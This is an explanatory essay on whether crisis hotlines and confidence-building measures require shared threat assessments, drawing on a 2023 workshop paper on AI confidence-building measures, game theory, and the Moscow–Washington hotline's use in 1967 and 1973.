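# Why Hotlines and Confidence-Building Measures Between Great Powers Depend on Shared Threat Assessments

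## What hotlines and confidence-building measures are, and what they are said to need

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Within hours, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over a crisis line the two countries had agreed on in 2008. The equipment worked, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), but Wei declined to talk.

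A hotline is a standing direct communication link between two governments or militaries, meant for use in a crisis. It may carry text, voice or video. The most famous one, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963, consisted of two telegraph circuits, one by wire and one by radio, as Puscas (2024) notes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. It was not the red telephone of popular memory. On some hotlines, calls are arranged by request. Under the 2008 arrangement between Washington and Beijing, one side relays a request for a call and the other has 48 hours or more to reply, although the agreement doesn't prevent them from talking immediately.

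Hotlines are one kind of confidence-building measure (CBM), a step, often voluntary, that makes a rival's conduct more predictable. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and let others observe them. A large exercise near a border looks much like the start of an invasion, and advance notice was meant to make a rival less likely to panic.

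These measures have modest aims, and none includes a way to compel officials to use it. In an earlier paper of the same title, Puscas (2022), a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote that they do not address the root causes of a conflict. She also listed the usual ways they go wrong: governments carry them out selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them when domestic politics change.

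### Threats and escalation

A threat assessment is a government's judgement of what could harm it, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Governments can look at the same evidence and reach different assessments. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain and France between the world wars. The French saw Germany as a greater threat than the British did, and after 1918 they kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. The British were more hopeful and thought conciliation might turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order.

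Jervis separates two parts of such a judgement: how menacing a government believes the other side to be, and how much it will give up for a little more safety. So two governments may agree that something is dangerous and still disagree about whether to act on it. For hotlines, a threat assessment is shared when both governments judge the same event dangerous enough to act on, even if they dislike each other or fear different consequences.

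Hotlines address the danger of escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation. In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), the American research organisation RAND counts such a rise as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Escalation therefore depends partly on perception, and a state can cross a threshold without knowing that its rival considers it significant.

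Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses it, as Germany did in 1917 when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare knowing this might bring the United States into the war. It is inadvertent when neither side intended it. A misreading can cause a disaster that nobody wanted. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. The ship carried Aegis, the most sophisticated air-defence system of its day. The commander of a second American ship nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgement and said nothing.

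A hotline can do little to prevent deliberate escalation, except perhaps by delivering a warning. It is mainly useful for preventing inadvertent escalation, where each government lacks a fact that the other could supply.

### The security dilemma

Much of the reason a government might doubt a rival's explanation, even a true one, is the security dilemma. Jervis describes this as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Individuals within a country mostly don't face this problem, since a homeowner can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe.

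A navy is different because a fleet strong enough to keep shipping lanes open, as Britain needed before the First World War, could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct because the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British fleet, a fact the Germans knew well and the British tended to overlook.

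The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in it. A government that is sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to assume that its rival is sure of them too. If the rival then objects to its new weapons, the government takes the objection as proof of bad intentions, because it thinks a harmless state would have nothing to complain about. Jervis finds this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty had a guilty conscience.

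A direct line can help by letting one side explain what it is doing before the other assumes the worst. As a reason for caution, Jervis cites British leaders in the 1930s, who understood the security dilemma rather well. They had concluded that fear and misunderstanding helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, with catastrophic results. Reassurance suits a frightened rival but not an aggressive one, and a government that receives a soothing phone call can't always tell which kind of rival is calling.

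### What the 2023 workshop claimed

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the proceedings of a 2023 workshop on the subject, held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and some chose to stay anonymous. The 23 named authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley and several policy institutes, but did not speak for their employers. No Chinese or Russian institution appears among the affiliations, which matters because the paper makes claims about why Beijing does not answer hotline calls.

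The workshop's subject was foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A prominent example at the time was GPT-4, which OpenAI adapted to run its chatbot ChatGPT. The authors feared that such models could lead to conflict if a system malfunctioned, if a leader or operator used one badly and inflamed a tense situation, or if uncertainty about an algorithm's behavior made it hard for a state to signal its intentions to an adversary.

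To organise their proposals, Shoker and colleagues used four groups, which they drew from a United Nations list:

- Communication and coordination, which covers hotlines and advance notice of exercises.
- Observation and verification, such as the flights over one another's territory that the Open Skies Treaty allows.
- Cooperation and integration, such as joint search-and-rescue missions.
- Transparency, such as reporting arms imports and exports to a public register.

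*Military confidence building measures*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five groups of measures that differ a little from the workshop's. It has no separate heading for transparency, and it includes two groups that the workshop left out: training and education, and military constraints, such as capping the size of exercises or covering the barrels of ships' guns. Leaving out the constraints fits the authors' view that states seldom limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. A hotline restricts no forces and reveals no secrets that the caller does not choose to reveal, so the usual reluctance to disarm does not explain a refusal to use one.

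The workshop's case for hotlines starts from the problem of the Vincennes, which is that when people and machines make decisions together, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a person ordered an attack or a system caused it by mistake. A hotline would let one government ask the other who or what was responsible. It would also let each explain its red lines, the acts it would not tolerate, before anyone crossed them.

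Shoker and colleagues observe that security norms affect whether a government makes or takes a call. They conclude that a working hotline "may require" the governments at either end to hold "common values" about the dangers of foundation models, and to share a belief that confidence-building measures lower the risk of needless escalation. They doubt that either condition can be assumed, because states routinely disagree about how severe a threat is and will pursue technologies that keep their own borders safe even at the expense of global security. This is the security dilemma applied to AI. They hope that other measures on their list, such as joint exercises and sharing incident reports, could bring the two sides' views closer.

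"May require" is a cautious phrase, and the evidence behind it is thin. The main evidence is the Chinese refusal during the balloon incident, for which Shoker and colleagues cite explanations that several researchers gave soon afterwards. Some held that the Chinese military considers transparency a disadvantage and thinks such channels make brazen behaviour seem normal. Another said that American officers' norms value avoiding escalation, while the first impulse in the Chinese system is to avoid blame for a mistake. Shoker and colleagues take these explanations to mean that the two powers interpreted the threat landscape differently.

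That reading goes further than the explanations do, because none of them is about how dangerous the balloon affair was. The argument about transparency concerns whether talking serves China's interests. The argument about blame concerns careers, and fear of blame could stop even a thoroughly alarmed officer from using the telephone. China's defence ministry gave another reason, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), saying that the United States, by using force, had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for an exchange between the two militaries. The ministry was treating a call as something to grant or withhold depending on the other side's conduct. Fortune also quoted Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, who attributed the trouble to a fundamental difference over what military hotlines are for.

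Austin asked for the call after the balloon had been shot down, when Beijing may have seen little left to defuse. The incident is therefore fairly good evidence that a government that doubts the value of talking will not talk, but weak evidence that the two sides must first agree about the danger. It did not involve AI, so it bears on foundation models only by analogy.

### Two conditions and four questions

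The workshop's claim is easier to test as two separate conditions. The first is that both governments regard the event as dangerous enough to act on. This does not require "common values", since governments with very different values can fear the same accident. The second is that both governments expect talking to reduce the danger.

Two governments can agree about a threat but disagree about whether a hotline is useful, or the reverse. Both may be equally frightened of a collision at sea, while one suspects that the hotline merely helps its rival to provoke and then apologise. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders hold roughly this suspicion and see the hotline as a way for the United States to escape the consequences of its own provocations. Or both governments may think well of hotlines in general, while one considers a particular AI malfunction too trivial to deserve a call. From the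 outside these failures look the same, because the phone goes unanswered in both cases. Better evidence about AI risk could help when a government considers a malfunction trivial, but it would not reduce suspicion of the hotline itself.

Credible sources also disagree about whether these measures require agreement on the danger at all. In principles published with an earlier version of its list, UNODA said that they "do not necessarily require a shared assessment of a security situation", but that they do require a shared desire to avoid escalation or conflict. This may conflict with the workshop less than it seems to, because rivals can disagree about the whole security situation, including who started the trouble and whose territory is whose, and still agree that a stray missile is an emergency. But a government can want very much to avoid a war and still think that silence, or a show of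 displeasure, is a better way to do it than talking.

A shared understanding of the risks may not have to come first, either. Puscas argues that in new policy areas these measures can themselves help to produce one. If she is right, two governments might set up a channel while they still disagree, and come to agree through using it. The workshop paper partly accepts this, since it expects exercises and incident reports to help build a shared understanding, but it treats the hotline mostly as something that depends on having one.

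The record of real channels can help to settle this. For each crisis or incident there are four things to find out:

1. Did both sides see danger in the event?
2. Did both sides expect that talking would help?
3. Did they use the channel?
4. What followed?

Evidence of whether a government saw danger, and how it viewed talking, has to come from something other than the call, such as what officials said at the time, what they told their own side, or what their forces did. Otherwise the argument is circular, because silence is taken as proof that the government saw no danger, and the absence of danger is then used to explain the silence. Outcomes also need careful interpretation, since a crisis can end peacefully for reasons unrelated to a call, and officials can lie on a call that goes through.

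The claim that hotlines work only when governments agree about the danger and have faith in talking is easier to refute than to confirm. A hotline that worked without either condition would count against it. A hotline that failed when both conditions held would not, because the conditions are said to be necessary, not sufficient.

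## Why a call is made, answered and believed

A hotline can prevent a war only if one government calls, the other answers and believes what it hears, and somebody then acts differently, for instance by turning a ship around.

Agreement about the danger matters most for making and answering the call, since officials have little reason to use a crisis line over an event that looks harmless. Confidence that talking can help matters at every stage, including whether the message is believed. A caller who expects no answer may not call, and an official who thinks rivals always lie may answer but believe nothing the caller says.

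### When a government answers

A simple rule captures the choice facing the government whose phone is ringing. It is an illustration, not a description of how officials think, and the numbers below are invented. The government answers when

p × r × L > C + M

- p is its estimate of the chance that the event will escalate if nobody talks.
- r is the share of that chance that it thinks talking would remove.
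- L is the loss it would suffer from escalation.
- C is the cost of answering, which includes blame, lost leverage and any information it gives away.
- M is the expected cost of emboldening the rival, who may take more risks in future if it can count on talking its way out.

The left side is the loss that the government expects to avoid by talking. Suppose that L is 1,000 and C is 10.

| How the government sees the event | p | r | M | Benefit (p × r × L) | Cost (C + M) | Does it answer? |
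|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and talking is harmless | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Hardly dangerous | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Dangerous, but talking would embolden the rival | 0.10 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 70 | No |

The governments in the first and last rows are equally worried about the event, but the one in the last row stays silent because it expects a conversation to lead to more frequent provocations later. If p rose above 0.14, the benefit would pass 70 and that government would answer despite its suspicions. Strong fear can therefore make up for some lack of faith in talking, but if r is zero, the call is not worth taking however strong the fear.

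Timing also affects p. The balloon had already been shot down when Austin asked for his call, so p may have been close to zero, and even a small C would then have been enough to leave the call unanswered.

The rule also wrongly treats a government as one person. An officer who fears blame bears C personally, while the whole country would bear L. If the officer counts only a tenth of L, the benefit in the top row drops from 50 to 5. The officer then doesn't answer the call, even in a crisis that their own government would want to defuse.

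### What a government gains by staying silent

Silence can also win concessions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied tacit bargaining, in which the parties cannot communicate fully or at all. In one of his puzzles, two people parachute into unfamiliar country. Each has a map, but neither knows where the other has landed, and they must meet quickly to be rescued. With one version of the map, seven of the eight people who tried the puzzle chose the same bridge.

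In another version, one player knew where both had landed and the other knew only his own position. Most of the uninformed players sat still, and nearly all the informed players gave in and walked the whole way. Schelling thought a radio that could send but not receive would be even better, because its owner could announce his position and say he was staying there without anyone being able to argue.

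A government may gain a bargaining advantage by not answering the phone. If both sides dread a collision and only the caller is trying to arrange a way out, the caller may end up making all the concessions. Jervis lists manipulating the communications system among the tactics for the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to make the other back down and both fear a crash. A government may also hesitate to call because, as Schelling notes, either side may worry that mere willingness to negotiate will look like excessive eagerness.

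Rivals can also settle some things without speaking, which makes r smaller. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on one another, which Schelling attributes to a largely tacit agreement. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Schelling explains the limits of the Korean War in a similar way, since the distinction between atomic weapons and all others was clear enough for both sides to recognise without discussing it.

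Silence probably does least harm where there is an obvious place to stop, and after an accident there isn't one. A stray missile looks like an attack, and the government that fired it can't correct that impression by doing nothing.

Even a message that gets no reply may be useful. Suppose one of two parachutists had idly remarked, before their plane failed, that he would head for the highest hill if he ever had to meet somebody down there. His companion would probably go to the hill, even if he had been about to call the idea stupid, because it was the only proposal either had heard. A text hotline can work the same way if the other side reads messages it doesn't intend to answer, but a voice line can't, because a caller whose call isn't answered never gets to speak.

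### Why the caller may give up

Suppose that placing a call does a government 5 units of harm, mostly by making it look anxious, and that a successful call brings 50 units of benefit. Calling is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer exceeds 5/50, or 0.1. A government that expects an answer one time in twenty won't call, because the expected benefit is only 2.5. The line then stays silent because the government expected no answer, and if the rival would have answered this time, no one finds out that the expectation was wrong.

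Jervis describes the same kind of trap with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and they all prefer stag to rabbit. But if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions has a reason to run first. Voicing the doubt makes things worse, because the others then begin to doubt him. Officials who complain in public that a rival never picks up may similarly weaken trust in their own hotline.

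It helps to keep the stakes of each attempt low. Jervis points out that rivals can break a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that neither loses much if the other lets it down. Routine test messages are small transactions of this kind. If the downside of making a call is 1 instead of 5, the call is worth making whenever the chance of an answer exceeds 0.02, and every reply gives the caller a reason to raise its estimate of that chance for the next call.

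### When a hotline makes provocation safer

The fear of emboldening a rival has some support in theory. In Schelling's example of two parachutists, one may know that the other will be careless with the plane if he is sure that they could both jump and find each other. The cautious man can force the careless one to sit quietly by refusing to discuss a meeting place.

Schelling applied this to the United States. American leaders would be more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if they thought the resulting war would stay limited. The Soviet Union might therefore refuse to prepare any limits, to deter them from using those weapons. The suspicion of American calls that Fortune attributed to Chinese leaders follows the same logic.

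Whether a hotline really does more harm than good is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that it cuts the risk from each incident by a share r (here the true share, and not a government's guess) and that the two sides respond by running more risky operations, an increase of g. Total risk is then (1 + g)(1 − r) times what it was before, which is a reduction only while

g < r / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the limit is 1, so risky operations would have to double to cancel the benefit. If r is 0.2, the limit is 0.25, so a 25% increase would be enough. For example, 20 naval patrols a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious clash, produce 0.20 expected clashes without a hotline. A hotline with r at 0.2 cuts the chance to 0.8% per patrol. With 24 patrols, the expected number falls slightly to 0.192, but with 26 it rises to 0.208, which is worse than 20 patrols with no hotline.

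A mediocre hotline is therefore the most worrying kind, because slightly bolder behavior can cancel its benefit. The inequality also assumes that the additional operations are no more dangerous than the old ones. If captains also sail closer, the limit on additional operations is lower.

A hotline that passes this test may still not appeal to both governments. If r is 0.5 and patrols rise from 20 to 30, expected clashes fall from 0.20 to 0.15. But the country whose coast the ships patrol faces ten more patrols, and it may object to them more than to the risk of a clash. It can therefore have a reason not to answer the hotline even if it sincerely agrees that the hotline makes war less likely.

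### Whether the listener believes the message

A listener first has to be sure who is speaking. Shoker and colleagues mention a faked video from March 2022 in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. They also warn of interactive fakes that can pause for the other speaker and carry on a conversation. A dedicated, secure line gives some protection against impostors, but none against a real official who lies.

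Officials can have reason to lie even when both sides would rather avoid a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than that. One of Fearon's explanations for why they might fight anyway is that each state knows things the other doesn't, such as how much it would suffer before giving in. Each has a reason to misstate these things, because a state that seems tougher gets a better deal.

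Fearon then lets one state announce in advance what it would fight for. If the state loses nothing by making the announcement, it changes nothing in his model, leaving aside cases in which the other state chooses its demands at random. The first state would say anything that led the other to demand less, whether or not it was true, so the other state learns nothing from the announcement.

German leaders reasoned much like this in July 1914. On 18 July Jagow, the state secretary for foreign affairs, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador there that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, and a faster line to Berlin would only have delivered it sooner to leaders who doubted it.

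Burdensome or risky acts, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe because a state that was bluffing might avoid them. But they can also raise the risk of war, which a hotline is meant to reduce.

Fearon's result implies that resolve is hard to convey over the telephone. But it concerns contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and many hotline messages are sent in other situations. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) examine when a listener should believe statements that the speaker can make without penalty. Their example is Sally, a job applicant whose ability the employer can't observe. In one version, Sally likes the demanding job only if she is able and the easy job only if she isn't. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. In another, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whether or not she is able, so the employer learns nothing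 from her claim to be able. A listener can therefore believe a statement if the speaker would want it believed only if it were true.

Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case, taken from earlier work by Crawford and Sobel. Sally would like to exaggerate a little, but not so much that she lands in a job she can't do. She can still convey roughly how able she is, and the closer her interests are to the employer's, the more precise she can be.

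"Our aircraft will use the northern corridor tonight" is believable if both air forces want to avoid a collision. "The missile was an accident" is harder to believe, because a government would want its rival to accept this whether it fired the missile by mistake or fired it on purpose and hoped to delay the response. Participants in the 2023 workshop wanted a hotline to establish who or what was responsible for an attack. AI makes this harder, because a government that ordered the attack could blame the software. The listener needs other evidence, such as a radar track that fits the story or forces that visibly stand down.

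Talk can also fail because nobody takes it seriously to begin with. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker has no reason to talk sense, and the listener is then right to keep ignoring it. Farrell and Rabin call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists even when the two have every reason to be honest with each other, but they consider it absurd in that case, because people ordinarily start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Still, two governments that had used a hotline for years mainly to trade accusations might well get stuck in such an equilibrium.

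Secrecy can make leaders more or less honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that the presence of a second audience can make a speaker's communication with the first more or less credible. A public threat is more credible because the leader may lose support at home if it proves empty, but public scrutiny can also make it very hard to admit a mistake. A private line is therefore probably better suited to admitting mistakes than to making threats.

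### What a true message can change

Even a believed message helps only if it addresses the cause of the danger. Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to shoot out of fear, which gives each a reason to fire first.

He turned the scene into a game between two states. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each state has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or because somebody launches a force by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance rises to 0.8 for one state and stays at 0.2 for the other, the steadier state attacks, because attacking is worth 0.1 to it and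 holding back −0.14. The more erratic state foresees this and attacks as well.

The tipping point is 0.5. Below it, both states choose peace, whatever the exact figures. Schelling wanted to see whether the two fears would compound each other. He found that they do so only when he lets people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation, because each then sees the other's nervousness and becomes more nervous.

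Schelling describes an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar in the house. Talking is of little use if one of them came to shoot, and most useful when both want to get out alive but neither is sure the other understands this. In that case, Schelling notes, if they could talk and check each other's understanding, they could agree informally not to shoot, and neither would gain by cheating.

Khrushchev tried to calm this sort of fear in 1962. Jervis recounts that when he signaled that he was willing to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, Khrushchev also assured Kennedy that the Soviet government was "of sound mind" and knew that an attack on the United States could not succeed. The Americans therefore had no reason to strike first.

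Then somebody has to act on what was said. Leaders can't bind their successors, or even themselves, so a promise made over a hotline is worth most when the other side can soon see whether the speaker has kept it. Simple requests also help. Schelling argues that when people can't bargain at length, they need limits that differ in kind and not just in degree. For example, "stop at the river" is easier to agree on, order and check than "advance more slowly".

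### Thresholds instead of common values

The government in the earlier example, which puts r at 0.5 and has no fear of emboldening its rival, answers whenever p is above 0.02 if L is 1,000 and C is 10. If two such governments put the chance of escalation at 0.03 and 0.30, their estimates differ tenfold, but each would still answer the other's call. If their estimates are 0.03 and 0.01, they are much closer together, but the government with the lower estimate doesn't answer. For both to answer, each has to be above its own threshold at the time of the crisis, and how far above makes no difference.

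The two governments don't have to fear the same consequences either, since any loss counts towards L. Schelling compares wary states to two business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault because they don't quite trust each other. If one can't afford a padlock, he says, the other should buy him one. In a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) argued more broadly for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less violent.

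On this reasoning, a call gets through when each government, judging for itself at that moment, expects the benefits of talking to outweigh the drawbacks. The workshop's "common values about the risks of foundation models" are more than this requires. Its other condition, a shared belief that confidence-building measures reduce needless escalation, is closer but not enough. It leaves out C and M, and a government can hold that belief and still refuse to talk.

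The workshop's practical advice is sounder than its formula. Incident reports could raise p for a government that has underestimated a danger. Exercises might lower M, since Shoker and colleagues expect them to reinforce the idea that confidence-building measures won't undermine any one state's security. Participants also wanted incentives that suit each country's social values, and these could lower C.

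Schelling's own list of preparations is more procedural. He wanted rivals to settle beforehand who would send and receive messages, on whose authority and over what equipment, and who would take over if those people were gone. These preparations may affect C as much, since it is hard to blame an officer for picking up the phone under standing orders.

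## The Moscow–Washington hotline since 1963

The proposal for a direct line between Washington and Moscow predates the Cuban missile crisis by four years. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials. Khrushchev and Kennedy both expressed interest in 1960. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962, and in June the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that covered such a link, but the negotiations then stalled.

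In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had to manage a nuclear confrontation over channels that took hours. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his embassy handed its telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that he would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl. On 27 October Khrushchev broadcast his reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) points out that Kennedy also had reason to doubt whatever came through the usual channels, because Khrushchev had falsely promised not to put missiles in Cuba.

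In the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*, Steven Miller argues that earlier arms-control talks had shown how differently Moscow and Washington saw the risks, and that the Cuban missile crisis confronted both leaderships with the prospect of nuclear war. In December 1962 the United States put forward a paper titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". In June 1963 Kennedy spoke of the superpowers' "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war, according to the Stanley Center for Peace and Security's 2020 edition of Miller's paper.

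Both governments had wanted a hotline before the crisis, which suggests that this common fear sped it up more than it created it. The two governments did not come to share values, but by December 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev could just about believe that neither meant to start a nuclear war, and that was enough for an agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It used teletype, which prints typed messages at the other end, although the original proposal had been for a telephone. Text gave both sides time to think. On the telephone, a leader might lose his temper, phrase something badly or be poorly translated, and the other might act on it in haste.

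The early link was fragile, and in 1965 a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable. Under a 1971 agreement, satellite circuits replaced the telegraph cables. A 1984 agreement added the ability to send images. Email, chat and video came later. Ordinary diplomatic communications were already about as fast as the hotline by the end of the 1960s, so speed alone can't explain why leaders kept using it.

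### The Six-Day War, 1967

Neither government used the hotline as war approached in the spring of 1967. On 14 May Egypt, a Soviet ally, expelled UN troops from the Sinai Peninsula, and on 23 May it closed the Straits of Tiran, which cut Israel off from the Red Sea. American officials had been speaking of a crisis since mid-May. Soviet officials at first saw no urgency, but the closure worried them, and on 27 May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson an ordinary diplomatic letter about "extreme tension" and the danger of war. Johnson replied the next day with a plea for parallel action, and Kosygin did not answer.

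Both governments therefore saw the danger for at least nine days before Israel attacked on 5 June, but neither used the hotline during that time. Simon and Simon (2017) suggest that Soviet leaders were trying to keep the United States from intervening rather than to prevent the war. If so, the two sides agreed about the danger, but Soviet leaders saw little to gain from talking.

Kosygin sent the hotline's first substantive message about six hours after the fighting began. It reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the *Editorial Note* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House, according to *The Liberty Incident*. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson (1967) promised to use American influence to end the fighting. His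 message took two minutes to arrive.

The start was still awkward. The American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and, on their advice, wrote "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Thompson's recollections are in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

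Both superpowers wanted to stay out of the fighting. Moscow also wanted a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal behind the old armistice lines, and it grew more anxious as its allies lost ground. According to the Office of the Historian, Washington wanted a quick end to the war and free passage for ships through the Gulf of Aqaba.

On 6 June the Soviet government could communicate faster with Washington over the hotline than with its own ambassador at the UN. Johnson asked Kosygin to support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson recalled that the Americans were elated, because they would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal.

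Johnson also complained that day about Soviet press reports that American forces had joined the attack on Egypt, and reminded Kosygin that he knew where the American carriers were. American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little effect. This time Soviet officials checked with their ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes take part, and the charges disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the check, and American diplomats spent days rebutting a story that Moscow had already dropped.

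On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American naval ship USS Liberty. The United States sent aircraft to the scene, which Soviet forces might have mistaken for the start of an intervention. Johnson used the hotline to explain what had happened and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message, and he passed Johnson's assurance on to Egypt. Thompson thought it made a big impression on the Russians. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that the line had served its intended purpose, according to the transcript in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

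This is the best-documented success in the line's history, and it doesn't quite fit the 2023 workshop's formula. The two governments could not have agreed on this danger beforehand, because Moscow didn't know of it. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin about the danger and explain why he needn't worry. His message was also easy to believe, since Soviet forces could watch what the aircraft did.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Israel was still advancing in Syria despite several ceasefire resolutions. At 8:48 a.m. Washington time on 10 June, he warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, possibly with military force, and that this might bring the two powers "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure the word "military" was really there. Richard Helms, the CIA director,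 recalled in Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* that he had never heard such low voices in a meeting of that kind.

McNamara suggested turning the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move to Moscow immediately. Johnson approved it, but his written reply was calm and contained no counter-threat. According to the times in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, the two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting was nearly over by the last one.

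Tension eased partly because the Americans saw on the televised Security Council session that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements, and Johnson passed this on. Moscow had meanwhile told a KGB officer, Boris Sedov, to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. He asked an American official over lunch, but by then the crisis was passing. A very fast line can push leaders to decide before slower but useful information reaches them.

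Scholars disagree about whether the line helped that morning. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the exchange might have prevented a confrontation, while Miller (2024) thinks the hotline intensified the crisis at that point. Both could be right, because Kosygin sent his threat and Johnson sent his reassurance over the line within an hour of each other.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, sorted the declassified messages by purpose and found that 85.7% were crisis management, 4.8% were threats or escalation, and 9.5% were mixed or unclear, which corresponds to 18, 1 and 2 of 21 messages. The official count is 20, of which 19 passed between the leaders and one repeated a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister. The one-message difference hardly affects the result.

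The percentages don't measure how much each message mattered. Only one of the 21 messages was coded as a threat, but that message, sent by Kosygin on 10 June, brought the most dangerous hours of the exchange. The coding also depends on how one interprets the sender's intentions. Kosygin's first message reads like crisis management, but Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies. They note that it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours.

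### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the American and Soviet leaders knew each other much better. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had met at two summits and exchanged 55 messages before the war. During October they sent 30 more, only eight of them by hotline and the rest through regular diplomatic channels, which by then were faster.

Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October, after Israel ignored a ceasefire he had worked out with Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state. He wrote of Israeli "treachery" and hinted that Nixon might know more about it than Brezhnev did, but said he expected Nixon to put things right. Nixon took responsibility for Israel's conduct and agreed to a second UN resolution. The two leaders exchanged five hotline messages that day and then went back to ordinary channels.

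On the night of 24 October 1973, after Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, Brezhnev sent Nixon an ordinary letter rather than a hotline message. He proposed that the two superpowers send a joint peacekeeping force and wrote that the Soviet Union might have to act alone if the United States would not take part. The Americans read this as a threat and raised their forces to DEFCON 3, the middle step on a five-step scale of military readiness. According to the 2020 article by Simon and Simon, Brezhnev, who waited eight hours for a reply, had expected Nixon to take the letter as a plea from a partner.

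The choice of channel may have had very little to do with why the United States responded differently to Soviet threats on 10 June 1967 and in 1973. Both times a Soviet leader threatened to intervene to save an ally from Israel. Johnson received the threat by hotline and sent a calm answer within the hour, though he also moved a fleet. The Nixon administration received it by letter and put American forces on alert. Johnson also had his advisers with him in the Situation Room, whereas in 1973 the Watergate scandal preoccupied Nixon, and Kissinger, who did not trust Brezhnev, had a large part in the American response.

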